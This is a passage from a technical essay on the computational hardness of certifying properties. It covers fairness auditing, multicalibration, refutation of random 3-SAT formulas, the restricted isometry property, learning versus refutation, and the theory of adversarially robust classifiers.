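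An especially strong cited result, published by Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues in 2012, shows that even when membership in some conjunction predicts 99% of the labels, finding any halfspace that predicts even 51% of them is NP-hard. A fast method for this task would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly. The result applies to both conjunctions and halfspaces, because a conjunction is a halfspace in which each required attribute has a weight of 1 and only people with all of them reach the threshold. It holds even when the unfairness is nearly the worst that the condition can measure.

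These theorems concern worst-case populations, and real ones may be easier to audit. Hsu and colleagues studied a simple case in which the attributes are independent and normally distributed. Auditing general halfspaces is still hard in this case if Learning with Errors, a problem related to noisy parity, takes close to exponential time.

The proof hides a direction in the space of attributes. It cuts the population into thin stripes perpendicular to that direction, and the classifier accepts people in every other stripe, with a little noise. A halfspace that cuts along the edge of a stripe contains an unmatched stripe of accepted or rejected people, so the classifier is slightly unfair to that group. To someone who doesn't know the direction, the decisions look like coin flips. If they really were coin flips, the classifier would be perfectly fair to every halfspace. An auditor who could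 tell the striped decisions from real coin flips would break Learning with Errors.

Hsu and colleagues' theorem applies even to an auditor who only has to say whether an unfair group exists. It also shows that, for any constant c, no polynomial-time auditor can always find a halfspace with even a 1/d^c fraction of the worst unfairness, where d is the number of attributes. Yet the hidden unfairness can shrink so slowly as d grows that anyone who knew the halfspace's direction could confirm it with a modest sample.

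Hsu and colleagues also show that auditing works when every halfspace's boundary must pass through the center of the population, so that each group contains exactly half of the people. Their algorithm, which still assumes normally distributed attributes, can approximate the worst unfairness as closely as desired in polynomial time, though a closer approximation takes longer. Other researchers had already devised tests for the properties of the data that such algorithms rely on. Hsu and colleagues argue that if the data pass these tests and the audit finds no significantly harmed group, the auditor can guarantee fairness for this family of groups.

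### Why the authors were still optimistic

The equivalence Kearns and colleagues found between auditing and prediction holds separately for each distribution, so a learning method that solves the prediction problem on a particular dataset also solves the auditing problem there. Logistic regression, boosting and neural networks often learn accurate classifiers from classes that are hard to learn in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues saw no reason why these methods should do worse when the labels are another classifier's decisions.

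This is a reasonable argument for trying heuristics but a weaker one for trusting them, because people usually judge a learning method by the accurate predictors it finds. When a regression fails to predict some labels, an ordinary user gives up or tries another method, but an auditor is tempted to report that the classifier is fair.

### The Learner and the Auditor

Kearns and colleagues also used auditing to train fair classifiers. They set up a game between a Learner, who picks a classifier, and an Auditor, who picks a group. The Learner tries to minimize the classifier's error plus a penalty, and the Auditor tries to maximize this total. The penalty is a constant C times the amount by which the group's unfairness exceeds the permitted level γ, and it is zero if no group exceeds γ.

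In each round, the Auditor looks for the group that the Learner's classifiers have treated worst so far. The Learner then trains a new classifier, giving more weight to mistakes on the penalized groups. The final classifier is a random mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds. At equilibrium, the mixture has nearly the lowest error that the fairness condition allows.

If both players can solve their learning problems exactly, a version in which the Learner adds random noise to its costs provably gets within ν of the best error in 4√n · ln(2/δ)/ν⁴ rounds, where n is the number of records and δ is the chance of failure. For about 2,000 records with ν = δ = 0.05, that is roughly 105 million rounds, each of which calls a learning algorithm many times. Kearns and colleagues therefore used *fictitious play* in their experiment, in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's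 past moves. Fictitious play is known to converge only in the limit, but each round takes little computation.

The experiment used the Communities and Crime dataset, which describes 1,994 US communities with 122 features from the 1990 census, a 1990 police survey and 1995 crime statistics. The task was to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. The Learner used halfspaces over all 122 features. The Auditor used halfspaces over 18 protected features, most of which described racial composition, income by race and the make-up of the police force. Linear regression replaced both learning algorithms, and the experiment measured the false-positive version of unfairness.

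Most runs had roughly settled after 8,000 rounds. The results ranged from an error of 0.21 with no unfairness to an error of 0.12 with an unfairness of 0.025. Always predicting low crime gives an error of 0.30, so even the result with no unfairness beat that baseline. An unfairness of 0.025 isn't negligible, since it allows a false positive rate 25 percentage points above the overall rate in a group whose low-crime communities make up a tenth of the data.

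In 2018, this was good evidence that the game could produce useful classifiers on a real dataset, but weaker evidence that they were fair. "No unfairness" means that the Auditor's regression found none, and nobody knows how much a perfect Auditor would have found. Kearns and colleagues also treated the 1,994 records as the whole population. If the records were a sample from a larger population, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee an estimate of even a single group's unfairness only to within about 0.03, more than the whole range of unfairness they reported.

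### When a heuristic finds nothing

If a heuristic finds an unfair group, anyone can check the finding, however unreliable the heuristic is. Given the group's definition, about 740 fresh records are enough to estimate its unfairness to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The records must be fresh for the same reason as in the test of a proposed parity.

If the heuristic finds nothing, either the family contains no unfair group or the search missed one. A larger sample doesn't help to tell these apart, because the difficulty is in the search. As in Bertolino and Strigini's analysis of software testing, a clean result is strong evidence only if the test would probably have caught a fault. Nobody knows how likely a regression heuristic is to catch an unfair group when one exists, though for Hsu and colleagues' stripes the probability is presumably close to zero.

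Some auditors might prefer an industrial optimization solver, which searches more systematically and can return a result showing that no unfair group exists. Hsu and colleagues warn against treating that result as a proof. Commercial solvers are fast partly because they use rounding and shortcuts that can discard a valid solution. Solvers whose "no solution" results are reliable are much slower.

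The auditor should also be careful about which class of groups the result covers. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) distinguishes the class that an auditing procedure actually searched from the class for which a developer claims good behavior. Earlier work often assumed that these were the same. An auditor who fits a regression and takes the single halfspace it yields has searched far less than "all halfspaces".

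An exhaustive search can provide the missing guarantee when the family of groups is small. With two protected attributes, halfspaces can divide 1,994 records in at most about four million ways, and a computer can check them all, but with the 18 attributes in the crime experiment that limit rises to about 7 × 10^43, which is too many to check.

### Multicalibration

Many systems output a probability instead of a yes or no. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses a risk score to decide which patients get a follow-up visit. The score is *calibrated* if about 30% of the patients with a score of 0.3 have the bad outcome it predicts, and likewise for every other score. A calibrated score can still be too high for older patients and too low for those from a particular clinic. *Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson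 and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every group in a chosen family.

Okoroafor describes each group by a function h that is +1 for its members and −1 for everyone else. For a score p(X) and an outcome Y, the multicalibration error is the largest value, over all groups h, of

Σ_v | E[ h(X) · 1{p(X) = v} · (v − Y) ] |

where the sum runs over the possible scores v, and 1{p(X) = v} is 1 for people with score v and 0 for everyone else.

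According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), the standard methods repeatedly call an auditing procedure to find a violation and then repair it. If the scores of some set of people are too high by r on average, the method lowers them by r. If that set is a share w of the population, this reduces the mean squared error by wr². The mean squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below zero, so the process must end if every repair fixes a violation of some minimum size. The audit is the difficult step. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) avoids listing every group by using an agnostic learner for this step, which works on one example at a time.

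*Multiaccuracy* is a weaker requirement, under which the scores need only be right on average in each group. It doesn't seem to avoid the computational problem. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) reduces agnostic learning to multiaccuracy, so a fast general method for multiaccuracy would also give a fast agnostic learner.

The number of samples needed is again manageable. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that about 1/ε³ samples are necessary for the error above, even with very few groups. Okoroafor reports that about 1/ε³ + log|G|/ε² samples are enough for a learner that can list the groups, so the requirement grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. For ε = 0.05 and 2^40 groups, the two terms are 8,000 and about 11,000, though the bound omits constants and logarithmic factors. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026)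 extends the analysis to a broader class of predictions, where the number of groups again affects only the log|G|/ε² term.

Okoroafor studies a learner that can't list the groups and must instead call an agnostic learner, a subroutine that returns the group best matching a set of weighted examples. For a family with VC dimension d, his algorithm needs about d/ε³ samples and a polynomial number of calls, whereas a learner with unlimited computation needs only about 1/ε³ + d/ε² samples. For d = 1/ε² and ε = 0.05, the difference is a factor of roughly 20, ignoring logarithms. When d is at least about 1/ε, he proves that any learner limited to polynomially many calls needs about d/ε³ samples. Nobody has such a proof for the block method or the DNF trick. Okoroafor's proof is possible because it restricts how the learner can access the family, so it doesn't show that any explicitly described family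 is hard.

### Checking someone else's score

A regulator usually wants to check a score that another party has already trained. Okoroafor shows that a good learning subroutine is not enough to do this for multicalibration, although Kearns and colleagues' equivalence suggests it should be. A modest number of samples determines the multicalibration error, but approximating it to within a small constant factor is NP-hard for some families, even when the learning subroutine runs in linear time. For these families, training a multicalibrated score is easier than measuring the error of a given one.

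The difficulty comes from the absolute values in the formula. Within one group, the outcome may be above the score at 0.3 and below it at 0.4, and the formula adds the sizes of both errors. To use the subroutine, the auditor must first guess the direction of the error at each score, and a predictor with m different scores has 2^m combinations of directions. Okoroafor shows that finding the best combination can encode MAX-CUT, the NP-hard problem of splitting a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them.

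With 20 different scores, trying every combination takes about a million calls to the subroutine. Okoroafor also gives a method that estimates the error to within a factor of about 4.5, apart from sampling error, with fewer than 80 calls.

A stricter requirement, *swap multicalibration*, is easier to check because it lets the auditor choose a different group for each score. The problem then splits into separate searches, so 20 scores need only 40 calls to the subroutine. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a low swap error also certifies a low ordinary error. But a classifier with a low ordinary error can fail this test, because its swap error can be up to m times larger. The check also needs more data, and it works only if the subroutine finds the best group. For conjunctions and halfspaces, no known subroutine does that quickly on every population.

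The subroutine can be fast when the family is simple enough. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) studies how much people could gain by applying an adjustment rule to a miscalibrated score before acting on it. It reduces testing for such a gain to proper agnostic learning, and auditing for it to improper agnostic learning. For a broad class of roughly monotone adjustment rules, the learner only has to find the best union of intervals on a line, which is tractable.

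## Certifying a property that almost always holds

An auditor's heuristic proves little when it finds no unfair group. For some kinds of object, however, we can expect no violations without a search, because probability theory shows that almost every object of that kind has none. Even then, there may be no known fast way to confirm that a particular object has none. Random logical formulas and random measurement matrices both have this problem.

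### Random formulas

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x1 or not-x4 or x7". Each clause contains three literals, each a variable or its negation. An assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula if every clause contains at least one true literal. In a random formula, each clause has three random variables, each negated with probability one half. The property to certify is that no assignment satisfies the formula, so a satisfying assignment is a violation.

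A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, because only one of the eight combinations of signs makes all three literals false. With n variables and m clauses, the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2^n(7/8)^m, which tends to zero if m/n stays above 5.19. With 1,000 variables and 6,000 clauses, the expected number is about 10^−47, and the probability that a satisfying assignment exists is at most that.

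The true threshold is lower, at about 4.267 clauses per variable according to a non-rigorous method from statistical physics. *A new upper bound for 3-SAT* (Díaz, Kirousis and colleagues, 2008) proved that almost all formulas are unsatisfiable above 4.4898. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) reports a proof that lowers this bound to 4.268, formalized in the proof-checking language Lean. Below 3.52, almost all formulas are satisfiable.

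A refutation algorithm has to prove that the formula it receives is unsatisfiable. *How to refute a random CSP* (Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer, 2015) defines it as an algorithm that answers "unsatisfiable" or "fail", is never wrong when it answers "unsatisfiable", and rarely answers "fail" on random formulas. A program that always answers "unsatisfiable" doesn't qualify, as *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026) points out, because it is wrong on satisfiable formulas, even though these are rare among random formulas with 6,000 clauses.

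Refutation is easy when there are enough clauses. *Random 3CNF formulas elude the Lovasz theta function* describes a simple method for formulas with n variables and cn² clauses, where c is more than 2/3. The method picks one variable x, which appears in about 3cn clauses. If x is true, the half of these that contain "not-x" must be satisfied by their other two literals. That leaves about 3cn/2 random two-literal clauses. Because this is more than n, the clauses almost always can't all be satisfied, and a fast algorithm can confirm it. The same argument applies if x is false, so the formula has no satisfying assignment.

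Better algorithms need on the order of n^1.5 clauses. Allen and colleagues also cite a proof by Feige, Kim and Ofek that short refutations almost always exist from about n^1.4 clauses, but nobody knows how to find them quickly. For a million variables, ignoring constant factors in the middle two rows, the thresholds are:

| Number of clauses | For n = 1,000,000 | What is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 4.268n | 4.3 million | Almost every formula is unsatisfiable |
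| n^1.4 | 250 million | A short refutation almost always exists |
| n^1.5 | 1 billion | Known fast algorithms find a refutation |
| (2/3)n² | 670 billion | The one-variable method works |

### Why 3-SAT needs so many clauses

The number of clauses needed for fast refutation depends on the type of clause. Allen and colleagues give an algorithm to prove that, under every assignment, the truth values of the literals in a clause look almost like independent coin flips across the formula. Proving this for every pair of positions in a clause takes about n clauses, up to logarithmic factors, while all three positions together take about n^1.5.

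Checking pairs of literals is enough to rule out a satisfying assignment for "not-all-equal" clauses, which require at least one true literal and at least one false one. In a satisfied clause, exactly two of the three pairs of literals differ. But if each pair differs in only half the clauses under every assignment, an average of one and a half pairs differ per clause, so no assignment can satisfy all the clauses.

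For ordinary 3-SAT, checking pairs of literals is not enough to rule out an assignment that satisfies every clause. A clause is satisfied whenever an odd number of its three literals are true, which can happen in four ways. If all four are equally common across the clauses, each pair of literals in a clause is distributed like two independent fair coin flips, even though every clause is satisfied.

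The gap between being unsatisfiable and being easy to refute is much smaller for not-all-equal formulas. In *The threshold for SDP-refutation of random regular NAE-3SAT*, Deshpande, Montanari and colleagues (2018) studied random formulas in which every variable appears in d clauses. These are almost always unsatisfiable once d reaches 8, but a standard convex-optimization method refutes them only when d is above 13.5.

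### How strong the evidence is

In 2002, Feige conjectured that no polynomial-time algorithm can prove, for most random 3-SAT formulas, that every assignment violates at least some fixed fraction of the clauses. The conjecture covers even formulas with a large constant number of clauses per variable, almost all of which have this property.

The evidence for this again mainly concerns restricted types of algorithm. Most practical SAT solvers produce proofs in a system called Resolution. Chvátal and Szemerédi showed in 1988 that when the number of clauses per variable is a large constant, almost all random formulas need exponentially long Resolution proofs. For the related problem of refuting random parity equations, a broad family of convex-optimization methods called sum-of-squares provably can't do substantially better than the known threshold. Li, Ren and Zhong note in *Many Proof Complexity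 Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) that this doesn't rule out other polynomial-time algorithms.

Similar conjectures have turned out to be false. *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density* (Chan and Xu, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that disproves the quantum version of Feige's hypothesis. Chan and Xu say that fast algorithms for strong refutation of ordinary 3-SAT still need about n^1.5 clauses.

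Below that threshold, more computing time can make up for fewer clauses. Raghavendra, Rao and Schramm (2016), in *Strongly Refuting Random CSPs Below the Spectral Threshold*, give algorithms whose running time rises smoothly from polynomial to exponential as the number of clauses falls. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) discusses an algorithm for all 3-SAT formulas that would take somewhat less than exponential time. But for counting solutions to formulas with one clause per variable, the paper's improved bound overtakes existing methods only at about 2^420 clauses.

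### The restricted isometry property

Suppose an engineer wants to recover a signal of p numbers, at most k of which are nonzero, without knowing which ones. Each of the n measurements is a weighted sum of all p numbers, and its weights form one row of a matrix X. In *compressed sensing*, the engineer recovers the signal from far fewer than p measurements.

This works if X nearly preserves the length of every sparse vector. X has the *restricted isometry property* (RIP) with sparsity k and distortion θ if

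1 − θ ≤ ‖Xu‖² ≤ 1 + θ

for every vector u of length 1 with at most k nonzero entries. If two different sparse signals gave almost the same measurements, X would shrink their difference to almost nothing. That difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, so RIP with sparsity 2k prevents this. Many fast recovery methods rely on RIP.

RIP must hold for every set of k columns, so one set that stretches or shrinks some vector too much violates it. With p = 1,000,000 columns and k = 100, there are about 10^442 sets to check.

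*Average-case hardness of RIP certification* (Wang, Berthet and Plan, 2016) compares the number of rows a random matrix needs in order to have RIP with the number a fast certifier needs. If the entries are independent and normally distributed with variance 1/n, the matrix almost always has RIP once n is well above k log(p)/θ². The proof uses another union bound. For a single vector, the chance of too much distortion falls exponentially with nθ². A finite grid of vectors can stand in for all the sparse ones, and the logarithm of its size is roughly k log p.

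The known fast certifier checks only pairs of columns. In a random matrix, the inner product of two columns is typically at most about √(log(p)/n). The certifier must allow for the worst case, in which the errors from k columns all add up, so it needs every inner product to be below θ/k. This requires n to be on the order of k² log(p)/θ². In most random matrices the errors largely cancel, but checking pairs can't prove that they do.

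Ignoring constant factors, with p = 1,000,000, k = 100 and θ = ½, RIP holds once the matrix has about 5,500 rows, while the fast certifier needs about 550,000 rows to certify it.

### Why fast certification seems to need more rows

Wang and colleagues' certifier may reject up to a third of random matrices, but it must never pass a matrix that lacks RIP. If occasional false passes were allowed, a program that passed every matrix would meet the requirement, since almost all random matrices have RIP. Because false passes are forbidden, the certifier must distinguish typical matrices from rare ones that look typical but lack RIP.

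The hardness proof constructs such matrices from graphs. In a purely random graph on m vertices, each pair of vertices is joined with probability ½. In a *planted* graph, at least a ½ + ε share of the pairs within a hidden group of κ vertices are joined. Wang and colleagues assume that when κ grows no faster than m^(1/2−δ), for some fixed δ > 0, no randomized polynomial-time test can reliably tell the two kinds of graph apart. More precisely, they assume that any such test's false-alarm rate plus its worst-case miss rate stays above 1/3 for large m.

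This assumption is weaker than the better-known planted clique hypothesis, in which all pairs in the hidden group are joined. A random graph on a million vertices almost never contains 40 vertices all joined to each other, so an exhaustive search would detect a hidden clique of 200. But known fast methods need a clique of roughly √m vertices, about 1,000 here.

The reduction turns a graph into a matrix by picking two separate random sets of vertices, one for the rows and one for the columns. If a row's vertex and a column's vertex are joined, their entry is a random positive number; otherwise it is a random negative one. The reduction chooses the magnitudes so that an equal mix of positive and negative entries gives a normal distribution. A purely random graph then produces an ordinary random matrix, which a certifier would usually pass.

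A planted graph produces a matrix with a hidden block of about k rows and k columns that has too many positive entries. If u puts equal weight on most of the block's columns, ‖Xu‖² is at least about 1 + ck²/n, for a constant c. With the proof's choice of k, n and θ, this exceeds 1 + θ, so the matrix lacks RIP and the certifier has to reject it. A fast certifier would therefore give a fast test for planted graphs, which contradicts the assumption.

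A refined version of this construction shows that for any α below 1, there are cases with n far above k^(1+α) log(p)/θ² in which no polynomial-time certifier works. In general, polynomial-time certification therefore needs almost k² log(p)/θ² rows. But in all the hard cases, θ shrinks as n grows. Wang and colleagues leave open whether certification is equally hard for a fixed distortion such as θ = ½.

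### Learning by refuting

Refutation is also connected to learning. Vadhan (2017) proves in *On Learning versus Refutation* that a class of rules has a fast PAC learner exactly when a fast algorithm can distinguish labels that some rule in the class fits perfectly from labels chosen by coin flips. Each label is a constraint on the unknown rule, so recognizing random labels means refuting the claim that some rule in the class satisfies them all.

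A learner that needs m examples to predict a new label correctly two-thirds of the time can be turned into a refuter. The refuter takes 10m labeled examples, trains the learner on m random picks, and asks it to predict the label of one more random pick. If some rule fits the labels, the prediction is right with probability at least 2/3. If the labels are coin flips, it is right at most 60% of the time, because guessing is right half the time and the chance that the learner has already seen the example adds at most 10%. Repeating this a constant number of times on fresh batches is enough to tell the two cases apart.

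Turning a refuter into a learner is less obvious, because the refuter never outputs a rule. Suppose it uses n examples and outputs "random" at most a third of the time when the labels come from a rule and at least two-thirds of the time when they are coin flips. If we replace the true labels with coin flips one at a time, the probability of "random" rises by at least 1/3 in total, an average of at least 1/(3n) per replacement. The refuter's output therefore carries a little information about individual labels.

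To label a new example, the learner inserts it at a random position in the list. Examples before that position keep their true labels, while the new example and all those after it get random labels. If the refuter outputs "random", the learner predicts the opposite of the new example's random label. Otherwise, it predicts that label. The prediction is right with probability at least ½ + 1/(6n). For n = 1,000 this guarantees only 50.017%, but boosting, a standard way of combining many weak predictors, turns it into an accurate learner in polynomial time.

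In *Agnostic Learning by Refuting*, Kothari and Livni (2017) prove a similar equivalence for agnostic learning. Their refuter must distinguish coin-flip labels from labels that are merely correlated with some rule in the class. If the refuter needs m examples, their learner needs on the order of m³/ε² to come within ε plus the refuter's tolerance of the best error. Their result applies to each input distribution separately, while Vadhan's requires algorithms that work for every distribution.

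This explains why the company whose filter failed to train couldn't easily find out whether its labels were meaningless. If a fast method could reliably tell noisy parity labels from coin flips, the company could use it to build a fast learner for the filter.

Researchers also use the connection to show that learning problems are hard, by assuming that certain random formulas are hard to refute. These results lose their support if the assumption is false. In 2014, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz based several hardness results on broad assumptions about refutation, but a year later Allen and colleagues showed that those assumptions were false. Vadhan notes that later work derived hardness for learning DNF formulas from a narrower assumption about random k-SAT.

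### Trusting the process or certifying the object

The figure of 10^−47 for a formula with 6,000 clauses describes the process that generated the formula. Someone who drew the clauses with a reliable random number generator and used the first formula that came out can rely on this figure. Likewise, an engineer who draws a random matrix with enough rows for RIP can use it without a certificate, because the risk that it lacks RIP is negligible.

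Someone who receives the formula from a stranger needs to consider that it may not have been generated at random. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the stranger hid a satisfying assignment in it, the probability that it is satisfiable is also about one in a thousand, and the 10^−47 chance that a random formula is satisfiable makes no practical difference.

The stranger can hide an assignment by picking one and discarding every random clause that it violates. This leaves traces, because the hidden assignment makes 4/7 of the literals true, so each variable tends to appear more often with the sign that makes it true. The stranger can remove most of this imbalance by keeping mostly clauses with an odd number of true literals. If all the clauses were like this, Gaussian elimination would recover the assignment. But if the stranger mixes in some clauses with exactly two true literals,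 finding the assignment becomes a form of noisy parity. The same distinction applies to a neural network that someone may have altered on purpose.

A matrix can also come from the wrong process without any bad intent. Wang and colleagues point out that scientists often can't choose their matrix because it comes from the data they have. A theorem about random matrices doesn't directly apply to a table of patients' measurements.

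Even when objects are really drawn at random, we may be unable to identify one that provably has the property. Li and colleagues give circuits as an example. In 1949, Shannon proved that almost all yes-or-no functions of n bits need circuits with on the order of 2^n/n gates, which is about 10^28 for n = 100. But the best proven lower bound for an explicitly described function is only slightly above 3n, or about 300 gates for the same n.

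A fast certifier would remove this limitation for RIP. An engineer could draw random matrices until one passed, which would take at most one and a half draws on average if at least two-thirds of them pass. That matrix would be guaranteed to have RIP, no matter who drew it. With the known certifier, such a guarantee requires roughly k times as many rows, and therefore measurements, as RIP itself does.

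## Learning a classifier that withstands small input changes

Nearly all image classifiers violate the property that a tiny change to a picture should not change its label, whereas almost every random matrix with enough rows has the restricted isometry property. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Security researchers first found such inputs for spam and malware filters, and others later found them for neural networks that recognize images and speech.

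Defining a small change requires a measure of distance. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The most common rule lets the attacker change each number by at most ε, often 8/255, which people barely notice. Other rules limit the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures.

The *robust error* of a classifier f is the probability that a random labeled example (x, y) has a violation nearby:

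P[ f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ within ε of x ]

With ε = 0, robust error is the ordinary error. In general, it is the rate at which examples fail a universal property, that the classifier is correct on every permitted version of the example. A few thousand test pictures would be enough to estimate this rate if the tester could decide, for each picture, whether any permitted change fools the classifier. But with 256 brightness levels and ε = 8/255, a CIFAR-10 picture has about 10^3780 permitted versions, too many to check one by one. Testers therefore usually run an attack, a program that searches for a version that fools the classifier. An attack can miss such a version, so it can underestimate the robust error on the test pictures but not overestimate it.

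Bubeck and colleagues listed four possible reasons why nobody had trained a classifier with a low robust error on large problems. Perhaps no such classifier exists, learning one takes too much data, the data suffice but the computation is infeasible, or nobody had found the right algorithm yet. People easily recognize slightly altered pictures, which is evidence that robust classifiers exist.

### When learning takes too much computation

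For a fixed classifier, whether any permitted change to an example fools it is a yes-or-no question, so the bound for asking many such questions of one sample also covers robust error. If a finite class contains a robust classifier, a learner with unlimited computing time can therefore find one from a modest sample. For data that a neural network with m weights and ℓ layers could generate, Bubeck and colleagues show that a sample on the order of mℓ is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. They take this as evidence against the view that robust classifiers are hard to learn because data is scarce, although mℓ is ten million for a network with a million weights and ten layers, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

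Their main result is a task that seems computationally infeasible even though the data suffice. It starts from two distributions on a line, each with nearly all its weight close to a few separate points. The points of one lie between the points of the other, yet both distributions have the same mean, variance and higher moments, up to order m, as the normal distribution.

To build the task, we pick k secret perpendicular directions in a space of d dimensions. Along each secret direction, examples of class 0 follow one of the two distributions and examples of class 1 follow the other. In all other directions, both classes are normally distributed noise. Anyone who knows the secret directions can classify an example by checking which set of points most of its k coordinates along those directions are close to. A small change to the input can't move most of these coordinates far, so this classifier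 is robust.

The data look like noise to someone who doesn't know the secret directions, much like the stripes that Hsu and colleagues used to hide unfairness. A statistical query returns only an approximate average, so it reveals something only if it lines up with those directions. As with parities, each query rules out a tiny fraction of exponentially many possibilities.

So far the task is hard to learn at all. Bubeck and colleagues then add one more coordinate, which is 0 for class 0 and a small number ρ for class 1. Now a learner can get every label right by looking at that coordinate, but an attacker who can move an input by ρ can erase the clue. The theorem covers any sufficiently small ρ and γ, where γ sets how robust the best classifier is. It has three parts, for examples whose length is on the order of √d:

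- A polynomial-time algorithm learns an accurate linear classifier.
- On the order of d examples are enough to find a classifier that is right 99% of the time under all changes of size up to about 1/√γ.
- To get 99% under changes only slightly larger than ρ, a statistical query algorithm needs at least 2^(d^c) queries for some constant c > 0, even if the answers are accurate to within an exponentially small tolerance.

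A problem can be hard in the statistical query model and still have an efficient algorithm, as noiseless parities show. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, relied on a cryptographic assumption instead. In their task, one class consists of random strings and the other of outputs from a generator whose strings look random to anyone who doesn't know two secret prime numbers. An extra coordinate again reveals the label. If the assumption holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn a robust classifier for this task.

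In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) point out that the known fast classifier for this construction tolerates only a constant number of changed bits, even with the secret primes, because it tries every possible set of changes. They fix this with error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that changed bits can be recovered. They assume only that one-way functions exist. Under that assumption, their task has a fast classifier that tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits, but no fast algorithm can learn a useful robust classifier. They base another such task on noisy parity.

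All these tasks contain a planted secret, and Degwekar and colleagues prove a general link to cryptography. Any task that has a fast robust classifier but no fast way to learn one yields a one-way function, and with some further natural properties it yields a weak form of public-key encryption. They would be very surprised if photographs of cats and dogs yielded cryptography, so they suspect that for natural tasks we haven't found the right algorithm yet. Their proof uses a demanding definition of "hard to learn", under which one fast attacker must defeat every fast learner, so a natural task could be hard in a weaker sense without yielding any cryptography.

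### When learning takes too much data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study a task with no secret in it. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + σz

where θ is an unknown vector of d numbers with length √d, and z is standard normal noise. The noise level σ can be as high as a small constant times d^(1/4).

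Suppose d = 1,000,000, σ = 20 and every entry of θ is 1 or −1. A single labeled example (x, y) is enough to learn an accurate classifier. The learner sets w = yx and labels a new input x′ by the sign of Σ w_i x′_i. The signal across the million coordinates adds up to about 1,000,000, while the noise typically contributes about 400,000 in either direction, so the sign is wrong about 0.6% of the time.

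If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.25, the best attack moves every coordinate by that amount against the sign of w_i, which shifts the sum by 0.25 Σ|w_i|. Because w is mostly noise, its entries have an average absolute value of about 16. The shift is about 4,000,000, four times the signal, so the attack almost always succeeds. If the learner averages yx over 30 examples, much of the noise in w cancels, the shift falls to about 760,000, and the robust error is below 1%.

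This averaging method needs on the order of ε²√d examples for ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no method can do much better, because with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learning algorithm has a robust error close to one half, however long it runs. For a fixed ε, a hundred times as many dimensions require about ten times as many examples. Bubeck and colleagues point out that, by their general bound, on the order of d examples are enough to learn a robust classifier for this model.

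The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the form of the data. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the pattern for its class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a learner that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 removes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why researchers made faster progress on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that are almost purely black and white. On MNIST, adding a rounding step to an ordinary network gave nearly the best known robustness against changes of 0.1.

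### When the attacker has the hard problem

Computational hardness can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) builds a task in which violations exist but are infeasible to find. The task relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can attach a short signature to a message, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, but signing a new message without the secret key is infeasible.

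We start with any classifier h that has low ordinary error α and many adversarial examples. Each input x now comes with a signature on x and with the public key, written in an error-correcting code. A new classifier checks the signature, outputs h(x) if it is valid, and reports tampering otherwise.

An attacker who alters x has to forge a signature for the altered version. The attacker can't substitute their own public key, because that would require changing more bits of the encoded key than is allowed. An attacker limited to polynomial time therefore succeeds with probability at most α plus a negligible amount. An attacker with unlimited time can take an adversarial example for h and try every possible signature until one is valid. Because signatures are short, the total change stays small, and this attacker succeeds at least as often as against h alone.

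Some systems can't just report tampering, such as a car that has to respond to a traffic sign. For such systems, Garg and colleagues give a task in which the label is whether the input carries a valid signature. The input contains many copies of the signature so that an attacker can't spoil them all. Attackers with limited computing power almost never succeed, while those with unlimited computing power succeed half the time. The signatures provide all the protection in both tasks, and a photograph of a traffic sign normally has no signature. Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar is possible for natural tasks such as image classification.

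### Is a system safe if nobody can find its violations?

The classifier with signatures is unsafe if we define safety as a universal property, because it has violations close to many inputs. We could instead define safety relative to a bounded adversary. A classifier would then be safe if no adversary with a stated amount of computing time, access and knowledge finds a violation with more than a stated probability.

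Cryptographers have assumed for decades that adversaries have limited computing time. Anyone with unlimited time can break a cipher that uses a short key for long messages, yet banks rely on such ciphers every day. Classifiers may be unable to withstand an adversary with unlimited time. For some theoretical distributions, researchers have proved that any imperfect classifier has adversarial examples close to nearly every input. Garg and colleagues suggest that certifiers might be able to give better guarantees for existing classifiers if they assumed the adversary had limited time.

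Such a claim can also be refuted, because an attacker who can break the system can demonstrate it in a polynomial-time test. Garg and colleagues show, however, that if limited attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones on a task with easily generated data, then some problems in NP are hard even on average. Proving such a gap would therefore also prove that P differs from NP. Until someone proves one, every certificate of this kind depends on an unproven assumption.

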